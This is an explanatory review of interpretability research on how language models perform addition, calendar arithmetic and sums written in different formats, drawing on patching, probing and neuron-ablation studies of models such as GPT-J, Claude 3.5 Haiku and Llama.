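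For 36 + 59, the features form two paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path looks up the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

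This procedure never carries a 1. The size path supplies the correct tens digit as long as its estimate is within 5 of the true sum. With a worse estimate, the model would still get the last digit right, but its answer would be off by 10.

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Training text contains many such explanations written by people, and the model can learn to produce them without access to the circuit that found the answer. The model had given its answer in one word, before any explanation. If it had written out the columns first, it could have used carrying to find the answer.

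### The same features outside written sums

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no plus sign. One was a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, in which the model had to predict that a period starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. Another was a column of costs that rose by a regular amount.

One surprising case was the dates in academic references. The journal *Polymer* published its volume 36 in 1995, and a model that has learned roughly when the journal began can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, whose sum ends in 8, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model reuses its addition features, because the researchers could predict the new last digit from how those features work in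 ordinary sums.

The features can also supply an intermediate result. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication, and the model answers 27. It is still unknown how the model detects that a text calls for adding a volume number to a year, or minutes to minutes.

The model therefore uses the lookup feature for more than written sums. The feature may also have formed through training on other text, such as tables and references, which require much unstated addition. Lindsey and colleagues examined only the finished model, so their work doesn't show how the feature formed.

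Reuse across arithmetic operations is less complete. GPT-J's helix worked almost as well for subtracting 23 as for adding, but it explained less of what the model used when multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5. In Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.54 between the important neurons for one operation and those for another. Different operations can evidently start from the same representation of numbers and then use partly different neurons.

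### Separate neurons for each digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku's size path treats everything but the last digit as a single quantity. By contrast, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found in *Modular Arithmetic* that Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and OLMo 2 7B appear to compute the units, tens and hundreds with different sets of MLP neurons, even though they read a three-digit number as one token.

To find the units circuit, the researchers looked for neurons whose activity distinguished the digits in the units column, such as 7 + 1 from 3 + 4. They then copied those neurons' activity from one sum into another. The model normally answers 347 + 231 with 578. With the units activity from 261 + 512 = 773, it should answer 573, and it did, though the intervention didn't work in every case.

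How often the answer changed in exactly the predicted way varied a good deal. The table gives the rates for addition.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Even the lower rates are far above what random disruption would produce, and the other digits usually stayed the same. But the circuits are large. The three together contained an average of 60% of the MLP neurons per layer in Llama-3-8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Many of the neurons in these circuits probably carry information about a digit but barely affect the answer.

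Baeumel and colleagues also examined some of the neurons that best distinguished digits and found patterns like those in the bag of heuristics. The units circuit contained a neuron for even results, and the hundreds circuit contained one for results from 900 to 999. They suggest that some heuristic neurons are parts of digit circuits, though they inspected only a small number of neurons, by eye.

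### Shortcuts that use only some of the digits

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, argue that models do arithmetic by applying learned rules rather than by computing. In their account, models first learn rules that predict one digit of the answer from as few digits of the question as possible, and learn more complicated rules only where those fail.

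Their main evidence comes from training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers with three to five digits and measuring accuracy for each digit of the answer. The first and last digits were right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy in the middle fell as low as about 10%. The last digit of 27 × 38 depends only on 7 × 8, and the leading digits of the two numbers nearly determine the first digit of the product. A middle digit depends on several partial products and the carries between them.

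Deng and colleagues varied the addition rule that models had to learn. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between learning a + b and learning a + b + 15. When the models had to give only the last digit of the sum, accuracy rose by 26.1 points for Gemma and 13.7 for Llama. Difficulty thus depended on the number of possible answers, and hardly at all on whether the rule was ordinary addition.

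These results fit the theory of shortcuts, but they aren't strong evidence against computation. One digit would also be easier than three for a model that added properly, and such a model could learn to add a constant 15. Middle digits of a product are harder to compute by any method. Deng and colleagues trained their models specifically for these tasks and didn't trace the circuits inside them, so their findings are better evidence of the order in which models learn digits than of how a pretrained model adds.

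### How far the accounts agree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how numbers are represented, Nikankin and colleagues describe the single neurons that use those representations, and Baeumel and colleagues describe groups of neurons. The lookup in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks as addition on a circle of 10 would if written as a table, and its size path resembles the long waves in GPT-2 XL. A model could have all of these at once.

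Some differences between the accounts are substantive. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to remainders after division by 3, 7 or 13, which circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 don't represent, and neurons that respond only when the two numbers are equal. They regard Fourier features as one part of a larger mechanism, and the helix's weaker fit in Llama supports this view.

The accounts also lead to different expectations about larger numbers and carries.

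| Account | Larger numbers | Carries |
|---|---|---|
| Circles, or separate paths for size and last digit | The last digit stays right while the size becomes less certain | No separate step; a poor estimate gives an error of 10 or 100 |
| Bag of heuristics | Accuracy falls where few or weak neurons support the answer | No separate step; a carry matters only if it weakens that support |
| Digit circuits | Each further digit needs its own circuit | Something must pass the 1 between circuits, and errors occur when it fails |
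| Symbolic shortcuts | The first and last digits stay right longest | The model learns digits that depend on a carry late |

Models' errors fit the first row well. Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. A digit circuit that missed a carry into the tens would also be off by 10, but its answer would always be too low. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, 45.7% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If the model had failed to carry, the answers that were 10 too low should also have been more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, but they were not significantly more common. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead suspect the errors arise in the last stage, where waves of period 10 raise the scores of the right answer and of the numbers 10 above and 10 below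 it.

The bag of heuristics explains errors in a similar way. On problems that Llama-3-8B got wrong, the heuristic neurons gave the right answer a little less total support than on problems it got right. Slightly more of these neurons were involved in the wrong answers, though Nikankin and colleagues had expected fewer.

Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the circuit for the units digit in Llama-3-8B also passes on the carry. They took that circuit's activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and put it into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 582 if the circuit passes on the carry and 572 if it doesn't. Across 200 such pairs, the answer without the carry gained much more probability. The model must therefore handle carries somewhere else, or get the tens digit in a way that needs no carry.

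The experiment doesn't distinguish between those two possibilities. With a rough estimate near 578 and a last digit of 2, a model should prefer 582, which is closer than 572. But in many other pairs, the answer without the carry would be closer, so an average over all pairs can't rule out a size path. Analyzing the two kinds of pair separately would be a simple way to compare the possibilities.

For sums of more than two numbers, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes representations that cluster by digit but vary continuously with the carry, so noise inside the model can push a value across the boundary into the wrong digit.

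There is less evidence about larger numbers, because most of these experiments use only numbers that fit in one token. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right when both numbers were below 100, but only 23% when they went up to 300. Part of that drop may come from the prompt, which included an instruction to output only a number in the first test but not in the second. GPT-J's number vectors also change abruptly at 100, so a helix fitted to smaller numbers may not fit larger ones. The two Llama models scored 98% and 97% on the same ranges.

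Models that read and write one digit at a time have to give the first digit of the answer before they have worked out the rest. Baeumel and colleagues examined Gemma 2 9B when it was about to write the hundreds digit, and found a large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit that shrank after a few layers, and no units circuit. They suggest that the tens circuit checks for a carry. That would be enough for most sums, but not for 345 + 255, where a carry from the units causes one from the tens. A model that checked only the tens column would compute 4 + 5 = 9, predict no carry, and start its answer with 5 instead of 6.

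## Months, weekdays and hours calculated by ordinary addition

Months, weekdays and hours repeat in cycles, so three months after November is February. A mechanism specific to months would therefore count in a cycle of 12, while mechanisms for weekdays and hours would use cycles of 7 and 24. Small networks that learn only one of these tasks do count in that task's cycle. Llama-3.1-8B instead uses its ordinary addition mechanism for all three tasks, then converts the sum into a month, weekday or hour. It makes most of its mistakes when the answer passes the end of the cycle.

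### Adding in a cycle of 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the same type of network as a language model, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. This means that counting starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it got nearly all the others right too.

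The network places both numbers on five circles. Pretrained models also put numbers on circles, but theirs suit decimal numbers, with periods such as 10 and 100. Here every circle returns to its starting point after exactly 113 steps. The network adds the two angles on each circle, using trigonometric identities, and then scores each possible answer c with a weighted sum of five waves:

score(c) ≈ Σ wₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

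All five waves peak together only at the right answer. The network needs no extra step to wrap round, because 150 and 37 are the same point on every circle. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five waves from the scores, the network did no better than chance, but with only those waves left it did slightly better than the intact network.

This circuit is the standard example of a dedicated mechanism. The network started from random values and had only one task, so the circuit can't have formed for anything else. Other researchers later found networks that average the two positions on each circle instead of adding the angles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both kinds follow one general method. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers that lie close together on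 one circle, and the network picks the number on which the groups agree. In both kinds, the circles fit the cycle of the task.

### The circle of months

Pretrained models seem equipped to use the same method for calendars. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the months in order around one circle and the weekdays around another. A model could add six months to August by moving half a turn around the circle to February.

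Engels and colleagues also tested whether Mistral and Llama use these circles. They gave the models questions such as "Four months from January is", moved the activity at "January" to another month's position on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activity at that word with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all the activity there with activity from a question about the other month.

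The experiment shows that the models can read the starting month from the circle, but not that they do the addition on it. Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle in Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the question, where the model works out its answer. They found a circle at the word for the starting month or day throughout the model. At the end of the question, they couldn't reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although information about the answer was already there after layer 18.

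A model can also have a circular representation that it doesn't use to calculate. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Spokes, not a Ring* that regularities in text can be enough to produce one. When they moved Llama's weekday activity gradually around its circle, the effect on later layers changed in steps, as if the model had seven separate states. Rotation by whole days would need only seven states, so this result doesn't rule it out. But it is another reason not to infer a method of calculation from the shape of a representation.

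### From August to 14 to February

For the question "What month is six months after August?", Feucht and colleagues' experiments point to the following steps, all within a single pass.

1. At about layer 15, attention heads copy "six" to the last position in the question.
2. By layer 18, they have also brought over the starting month. August now acts as the number 8.
3. The MLP block in layer 18 combines the two into 14.
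4. Later layers turn 14 into February.

The researchers searched for a small part of the residual stream that carried each quantity. For questions about months, they needed only 8 of the 4,096 dimensions. They adjusted the choice of dimensions until swapping their contents between two questions gave the predicted answer. For example, putting the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "two months after October", which is December.

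The table shows how often such swaps gave the predicted answer on new pairs of questions. The researchers swapped the two inputs just before the MLP block in layer 18 and the result just after it.

| Task | Starting point | Number to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Written sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

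Swaps of the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often just after the block than before it, so the block had apparently combined the month with the number to add. In written sums, the two inputs were harder to separate even before the block.

Feucht and colleagues ran a separate search for each of the four tasks, and all four searches led to the same layer. This alone would be weak evidence that the model reuses one mechanism across tasks, because a single MLP block can contain several mechanisms.

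### Moving totals between sums and calendars

The stronger evidence comes from patching between tasks. When the researchers patched the result of a sum into a calendar question, the model converted it to the predicted month, day or hour at least 40% of the time. For months, it was about as accurate as it normally is on questions with similar totals.

In the other direction, the researchers copied the layer 18 activity from a month question into the model as it processed a written sum. The model then gave the expected total, or that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The patch never made a month more likely as the answer, so that activity still represented a number.

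The number was an ordinary sum that had not been wrapped around at twelve. "Six months after March" and "eighteen months after March" both lead to September, but after patching, the first gave 9 and the second gave 21, which would be the same point on a circle of twelve. The extra 100 also makes sense if the model adds on decimal circles, because 14 and 114 share a position on the circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Calendar questions never involve totals that large, so the model can answer them without representing the hundreds.

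Weekdays fit this pattern less well. Patching from weekday questions into sums gave totals that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has no settled numbering because people don't agree on which day starts the week. In a different experiment, their results were most consistent when they counted Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

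### Steering with probes that had never seen a month

Feucht and colleagues next trained linear probes, using only written sums, to detect the total's position on circles of different periods. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the researchers applied the same probes to calendar questions, they again found the total on these circles.

They then used the probes to change the total. Four months after March is 3 + 4 = 7, or July. If they moved the activity to the positions for 6, the model should answer June. On average across the questions, these changes made the intended month, day or hour more likely. This is good evidence of reuse, because they derived the directions they altered entirely from sums.

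However, they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the study, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Steering was also inconsistent, working for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failing with "three months after January". So the later layers can read a total from these circles, but in normal use they probably also rely on information that the probes missed.

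### The 28 neurons

To find the neurons that do the adding, the researchers measured how much of each layer 18 neuron's output went into the dimensions that carried the result. For written sums, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons, passed their threshold. For the other tasks, 26 neurons passed for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All of these were among the 28 except one hours neuron.

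Months and sums score only 16/28, or 0.57, on the formula for circuit overlap, even though every month neuron is also a sum neuron. The sum neurons that months don't need have longer periods and matter mainly for larger totals. Still, 0.57 is high for circuits made of single neurons. Li and Subramani found that such circuits usually had almost nothing in common across different tasks, though they searched whole models and used a different method.

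The next table shows accuracy when the researchers switched off either these 28 neurons or all the other MLP neurons in layer 18. Its calendar questions add at most one full cycle, which is 12 months, 7 days or 24 hours.

| Task | Normal | 28 neurons off | All others in the layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
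| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The 28 neurons therefore account for most of layer 18's contribution to all four tasks. They are only part of the adding mechanism. The researchers left every other layer intact, and the model still got 24% of sums right without them, compared with 0.5% by chance. Nikankin and colleagues looked for everything that contributes to addition in Llama-3-8B and needed about 200 neurons in each of many layers.

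Each of the 28 neurons belongs to one circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons for the circle of 5 each push towards some position on it, and together they point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The neurons for the other circles do the same for their remainders. Two neurons only distinguish odd totals from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues switched off those two, probability moved from the correct month to the months next to it.

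The neurons also suggest how the model combines the two inputs. Adding angles involves multiplication, which Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find in GPT-J, but each MLP neuron in Llama computes two values and multiplies them. In hours questions, 17 of the 28 neurons take one value mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the number to add. One neuron's first value is high when the hour is a multiple of five, and its second is high when the number to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. In written sums, both values in these same neurons depend on both numbers.

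Goodfire suggests that models reuse mechanisms across related tasks because this is an efficient use of their limited parameters. This is plausible, but the study examined only the finished model, so it can't show how the sharing arose.

### Errors after December

When the offset is at most one cycle, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answers 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions. For offsets in the second cycle, such as 13 to 24 months, accuracy falls to between 45% and 51% on all three tasks.

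The total explains the errors better than the offset does. If January counts as 1, a month question wraps round only when the total is above 12. There are 144 month questions with offsets from 1 to 12, and 66 of them don't wrap. The model got all 66 right, so its 26 mistakes were all among the other 78. The next table covers offsets of up to two cycles and groups the questions by total.

| Total | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
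|---|---|---|---|
| In the first cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| In the second cycle | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| In the third cycle | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

The weekday column is less certain than the others because it depends on counting Monday as 1, and the model may number the days differently. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) extends the month questions to totals of up to 96. The model's overall accuracy on these questions is only 36.3%, although it gets every total up to 12 right.

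Difficulty with adding is unlikely to be why the model gets month questions wrong, since it gets 97% of written sums right when both numbers are between 1 and 100. Feucht and colleagues also used patching to move the model's activity from month questions into written sums. The model then gave the correct total in 63% of interventions, including some where it had answered the month question wrongly. For example, twenty months after October is 10 + 20 = 30, which corresponds to June. The model didn't answer June, but it answered 30 when its activity was moved into a written sum.

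This is a readout failure, in which the model's output is wrong even though researchers can recover the correct value inside the model. Here the problem seems to lie in converting the total to a month. The opposite patch supports this, because when the researchers supplied a total from a written sum, the model's accuracy still fell as the total grew, much as it did on ordinary month questions. Some errors may have a different cause. Where patching failed to recover the correct total, either the model had the wrong total or the patch didn't work.

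Feucht and colleagues didn't investigate how the model makes the conversion. The model doesn't seem able to take remainders in general. When they asked it questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod 12?", its accuracy was low, as it was for 7, 24 and most other cycle lengths. Even when the totals were in the same range as in the calendar questions, it did worse than on the calendar questions. Perhaps it has learned separate links between particular numbers and months, such as 14 and February, and these links are weaker for larger numbers that seldom stand for months in text. This is a guess, but it would explain both the errors and the poor results on explicit remainders.

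Accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. When Feucht and colleagues asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, accuracy fell from 81% to 19% for the same months and offsets. Engels and colleagues had found that the earlier Llama 3 8B got 143 of the 144 month questions right, so it must have answered at least 77 of the 78 that wrap round. They worded the question differently and compared only the scores of the twelve months, ignoring other possible outputs. So models in this family can wrap round, and the percentages describe particular tests rather than a fixed limit. On weekdays the earlier model did worse, with Llama 3 8B getting only 29 of 49 right in Engels and colleagues' test, compared with 92% for Llama-3.1-8B in the later one.

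### What a dedicated month circuit would do instead

If Llama had a circuit for months like Nanda and colleagues' circuit for the cycle of 113, it should behave differently in several tests. The predictions in this table are inferences from the small networks, because Feucht and colleagues had no such month circuit to compare with Llama's.

| Test | Prediction for a circle of twelve | Result in Llama-3.1-8B |
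|---|---|---|
| Questions that wrap round | As accurate as other questions | 55% right, compared with 100% |
| Patching totals of 9 and 21 into a sum | The same effect, since both mean September | Answers of 9 and 21 |
| Switching off the neurons for sums | Little effect on months | Accuracy falls from 81% to 37% |

A circuit that placed the months on a circle of twelve positions would still make mistakes. If the positions were imprecise, it would confuse neighbouring months, and should confuse December with January as often as June with July. It might also fail on offsets above twelve if it had never learned where to put them on the circle.

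The wrap-round errors alone don't prove that the model reuses ordinary addition, because a dedicated mechanism that moved along a list from January to December would also have trouble at the end. The errors are evidence against a mechanism that counts around a circle of twelve months, but the evidence against a separate list comes from the patching and the shared neurons.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports that light further training on calendar questions sharpened the decimal circles in layer 18 but not those of other periods. The training therefore adjusted the mechanism the model already had, rather than producing a circle of twelve, which might have handled the wrap from twelve back to one better.

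### Other models and other questions

Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they warn that others may work differently. They also left out questions that require counting backwards, such as four months before July, and questions about the distance between two months.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, tested a related problem in Llama-3.1-8B and six other models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Their prompts say that a conference running from January to March takes as long as one running from May to some other month. The model has to work out the two-month gap before it can answer July. In Llama, the gap mattered most in layers 15 to 17, and the answer mattered more from about layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found the adding neurons. The other models went through the same stages in the same order. A gap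 that a model had worked out from hours could also be used for months, which suggests that the tasks share some mechanisms. But Arora and colleagues sorted the models' activity by the final month, so their results don't show whether the other models also reach a total such as 14 before answering February.

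## The same sum written in digits, words, code and other languages

"Forty-four plus twenty-two" differs from 44 + 22 only in notation, but a question about months also requires the model to turn the total into a month.

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model learned from and the inputs it is later given. Most shifts change several things at once, often including how hard the problem is, but a change of notation keeps the numbers and the answer the same. A model that can do a sum in digits but not in words can add, so either it has a separate, weaker mechanism for words or it fails to use the one it has for digits.

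### Accuracy in four formats

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models came from six families and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each sum involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers, each two or three digits long. The prompt included one worked example in the same format, and the models answered without writing out any steps.

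| Format | Example | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Every model did at least as well in English as in Spanish, and at least as well in Spanish as in Italian. The last column compares the circuit for each format with the circuit for digits.

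### Finding the digit circuit

The researchers paired each sum with its opposite, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and recorded the model's own answer to each. Suppose the answers are 66 and 22. Copying an important neuron's activity from 44 + 22 into 44 − 22 should move the model from 22 towards 66. Activation patching would take one run per neuron, so de Varda and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once:

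score of a neuron = (activity on 44 + 22 − activity on 44 − 22) × sensitivity

The sensitivity is the rate at which the model's preference for 66 over 22 changes with the neuron's activity. The preference is scaled to equal 0 on 44 − 22 and 1 on 44 + 22. The digit circuit is the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest average scores on sums in digits. All scores come from the last position in the prompt, where the model starts its answer.

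A neuron that is equally active for 44 + 22 and 44 − 22 scores zero, even if both calculations depend on it. The digit circuit therefore leaves out neurons such as those that only represent the 44.

Using the model's own answers matters most in Italian, where they are usually wrong, because a search for neurons that favour the right answer would find a circuit the model isn't using.

De Varda and colleagues also measured how strongly each sum written in words engages the digit circuit. They call this the sum's loading and calculate it by adding up the scores of the circuit's neurons on that sum. If the loading is 0.4, copying the activity of all these neurons from the plus version into the minus version should move the model about 40% of the way to the other answer.

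### What engaging the circuit predicts

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.145 share about a quarter of their neurons. For Spanish and Italian, the share is about 14% and 13%. Two random sets of 1% of the neurons would have an overlap of only about 0.005. The models thus do sums in words partly with the neurons they use for digits, and the format with the most shared neurons also has the highest accuracy.

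Models with more overlap between digits and English did better on sums written in English, with a correlation of 0.75 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though with only 13 models the Italian figure could be due to chance. These correlations can't show that overlap causes accuracy, because more capable models may have more of both for some other reason.

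Comparing individual sums within one model avoids that problem. Sums that a model got right loaded more on the digit circuit than sums it got wrong, in every combination of model and language with at least 30 right answers. The link was moderate, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian.

Answers were almost always wrong when a sum hardly engaged the digit circuit. They were more likely to be right when it engaged the circuit strongly, but could still be wrong. De Varda and colleagues conclude that loading predicts failure more reliably than success. This would make sense if the circuit does only one stage of the work. A model that misreads "quarantaquattro" as 40 could add correctly and still give the wrong total, and a model that finds the right total could fail to put it into words.

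Attribution patching gives only an estimate, so the researchers also copied the circuit's activity from the plus version of each sum into the minus version. Again, the model tended to be more likely to get a sum right if this moved it further towards the plus answer. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much weaker when they copied the activity of random neurons instead.

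The researchers tested whether the circuit in Llama-3.1-8B has to be found using digit sums. They chose sums so that the model was right on 80% of them in each format, then found a circuit for every format. Each circuit predicted accuracy in all the other formats, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. So the "digit circuit" is probably a sample of an arithmetic circuit that all four formats use to different degrees. Digit sums are convenient for finding it because the models usually get them right. A circuit found using only digit sums that Llama got wrong barely predicted accuracy in the other formats, but it was also less reliable because it was based on 400 sums rather than 1,600.

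This suggests that models borrow a routine across formats, though experiments on finished models can't show which format it formed for.

### Loading compared with probes and uncertainty

A measure of internal activity is useful for prediction only if it adds information that simpler measures lack, so De Varda and colleagues compared loading with four alternatives in Llama-3.1-8B. Two were linear probes trained on 2,000 other sums in digits to predict whether the model would be right. The other two, taken from the model's output, were the average log-probability of its answer and the entropy of its next token, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on one.

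The table shows how much of the variation between right and wrong answers the analysis attributed to loading and to entropy when it included all five measures.

| Language | Loading | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as both probes in every language, and it doesn't need marked answers. But the probes were trained only on sums in digits, and might have done better if trained on sums in words. Entropy doesn't need marked answers either, and it is much easier to compute. If the only goal is to know which answers to distrust, entropy is the better single measure, especially in Spanish. Loading adds some information to entropy and also suggests a reason for the error.

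That reason is still uncertain because the five measures didn't include the number of terms in the sum or the size of the numbers. If longer sums engage the circuit less and are also harder for other reasons, some of loading's predictive power would come from difficulty alone.

### A shared core for symbols, stories and code

A sum can also appear in a short story or a line of Python. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared these two formats with plain symbols in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They looked for heuristic neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern such as an even result. In all three formats, the model had to answer with a single number token.

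Plain symbols weren't always the easiest format. The next table shows accuracy on multiplication, with no worked example in the prompt.

| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

The smallest model was more than three times as accurate in code as in symbols, so it can multiply much better than its score in symbols suggests.

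Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each format, using only problems that the model got right, and kept those that ranked highly in all three. For addition in Llama-3-8B, this shared core had 784 neurons from layer 16 onwards. The overlap between formats was greatest when they kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

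They then replaced the activity of all the MLP neurons outside the shared core in these layers with its average. For addition and subtraction, a core of moderate size preserved nearly all of the model's performance in every format. Switching off the core alone greatly reduced performance, while switching off as many random neurons had little effect. The researchers left the attention heads and all the earlier layers intact, so these tests concern only the last part of the calculation.

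The shared neurons also tended to respond to the same patterns in each format. For addition, 54% of the labeled neurons had exactly the same kinds of pattern in all three formats, compared with 5% expected by chance. For multiplication, only 20% did, though most neurons kept at least some of their labels.

Earlier stages seem to differ more between formats. Naganna and colleagues note that other researchers had identified a small set of attention connections that brings the numbers in a plain sum to the last position, but had found that these connections weren't enough for word problems or code. Different formats may therefore need different routes for collecting the numbers but use the same neurons at the end.

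### Repairing a failed answer

Sometimes a model solves a problem written as code or as a word problem but gets the same problem wrong in symbols. Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. For division, it corrected about 90% when the successful run used a word problem, but the results varied more when it used code. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

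Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures arise because the model has the right circuit but puts it into the wrong state. But their repairs may have worked simply because the activity they copied from the successful run already contained the answer. That run had the same numbers as the failed one, and therefore the same answer. They copied activity at the last position in late layers, and in Llama-3-8B a linear probe can read the answer there from layer 19 onward.

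The labels of the shared neurons support this explanation. Nearly four in five of the labels for addition written in symbols describe the result, such as its size or its digits, and the rest describe the numbers in the question. In the same model, Baeumel and colleagues copied neuron activity from one sum into another with different numbers, and the second sum's answer often changed to include a digit from the first sum's answer.

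A donor with different numbers would distinguish the two possibilities. Suppose the model fails on 226 − 68 in symbols, and the donor is 300 − 100 in code. The model should output 200 if the copied activity contains an answer, and 158 if the activity only puts the circuit into a working state. Naganna and colleagues included donors with different numbers in their design, but they base their argument on the comparison with random neurons, which can't distinguish the two.

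A stronger test would transfer only one of the numbers. For example, the donor could be 226 − 50 in code and the target 300 − 68 in symbols. If only the first number carried over, the model should answer 226 − 68 = 158, which is neither the donor's answer nor the target's. Feucht and colleagues made this kind of swap within calendar questions.

The repairs show that the late layers can use activity from a story or a program to answer a sum in symbols, but not what went wrong in the failed run. The error may have occurred before the shared neurons became active.

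### Sums in number words

The shared neurons in Naganna and colleagues' study might also reflect the form of the answer, since the model had to produce the same number token in every format. Kisako and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing sums written and answered in digits, such as "27", with sums written and answered in words, such as "twenty-seven". They searched for circuits in five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, on ten tasks.

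The table gives some of their faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B. Each row shows how much of the model's performance on each task remains when only that row's circuit has clean activity.

| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Verb agreement | Pronouns | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Sums in words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
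| Verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Pronouns | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Categories | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

Verb agreement means choosing "are" rather than "is" after "the keys on the cabinet". The score of 1.60 is above 1 because the circuit separates right from wrong verbs more strongly than the whole model does.

The circuits for sums written in digits and in words are almost interchangeable. On sums in words, the digit circuit scores 0.48 and the word circuit scores 0.51. A shared answer token can't explain this, because the two formats have different answer tokens.

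To check that the circuits reflect calculation and not just the presence of numbers, Kisako and colleagues had the models rewrite expressions without working them out, turning 2 * 12 + 3 into "two times twelve plus three" or the reverse. The circuits for rewriting resembled each other more than the circuits for sums. In Llama, the rewriting circuits still scored 0.41 and 0.42 on sums in digits. The researchers suspect that these circuits, fixed at 2.5% of the model's connections, contained more than rewriting needs. When they cut each circuit in Qwen3-8B down to what its own task needed, the rewriting circuits transferred less well.

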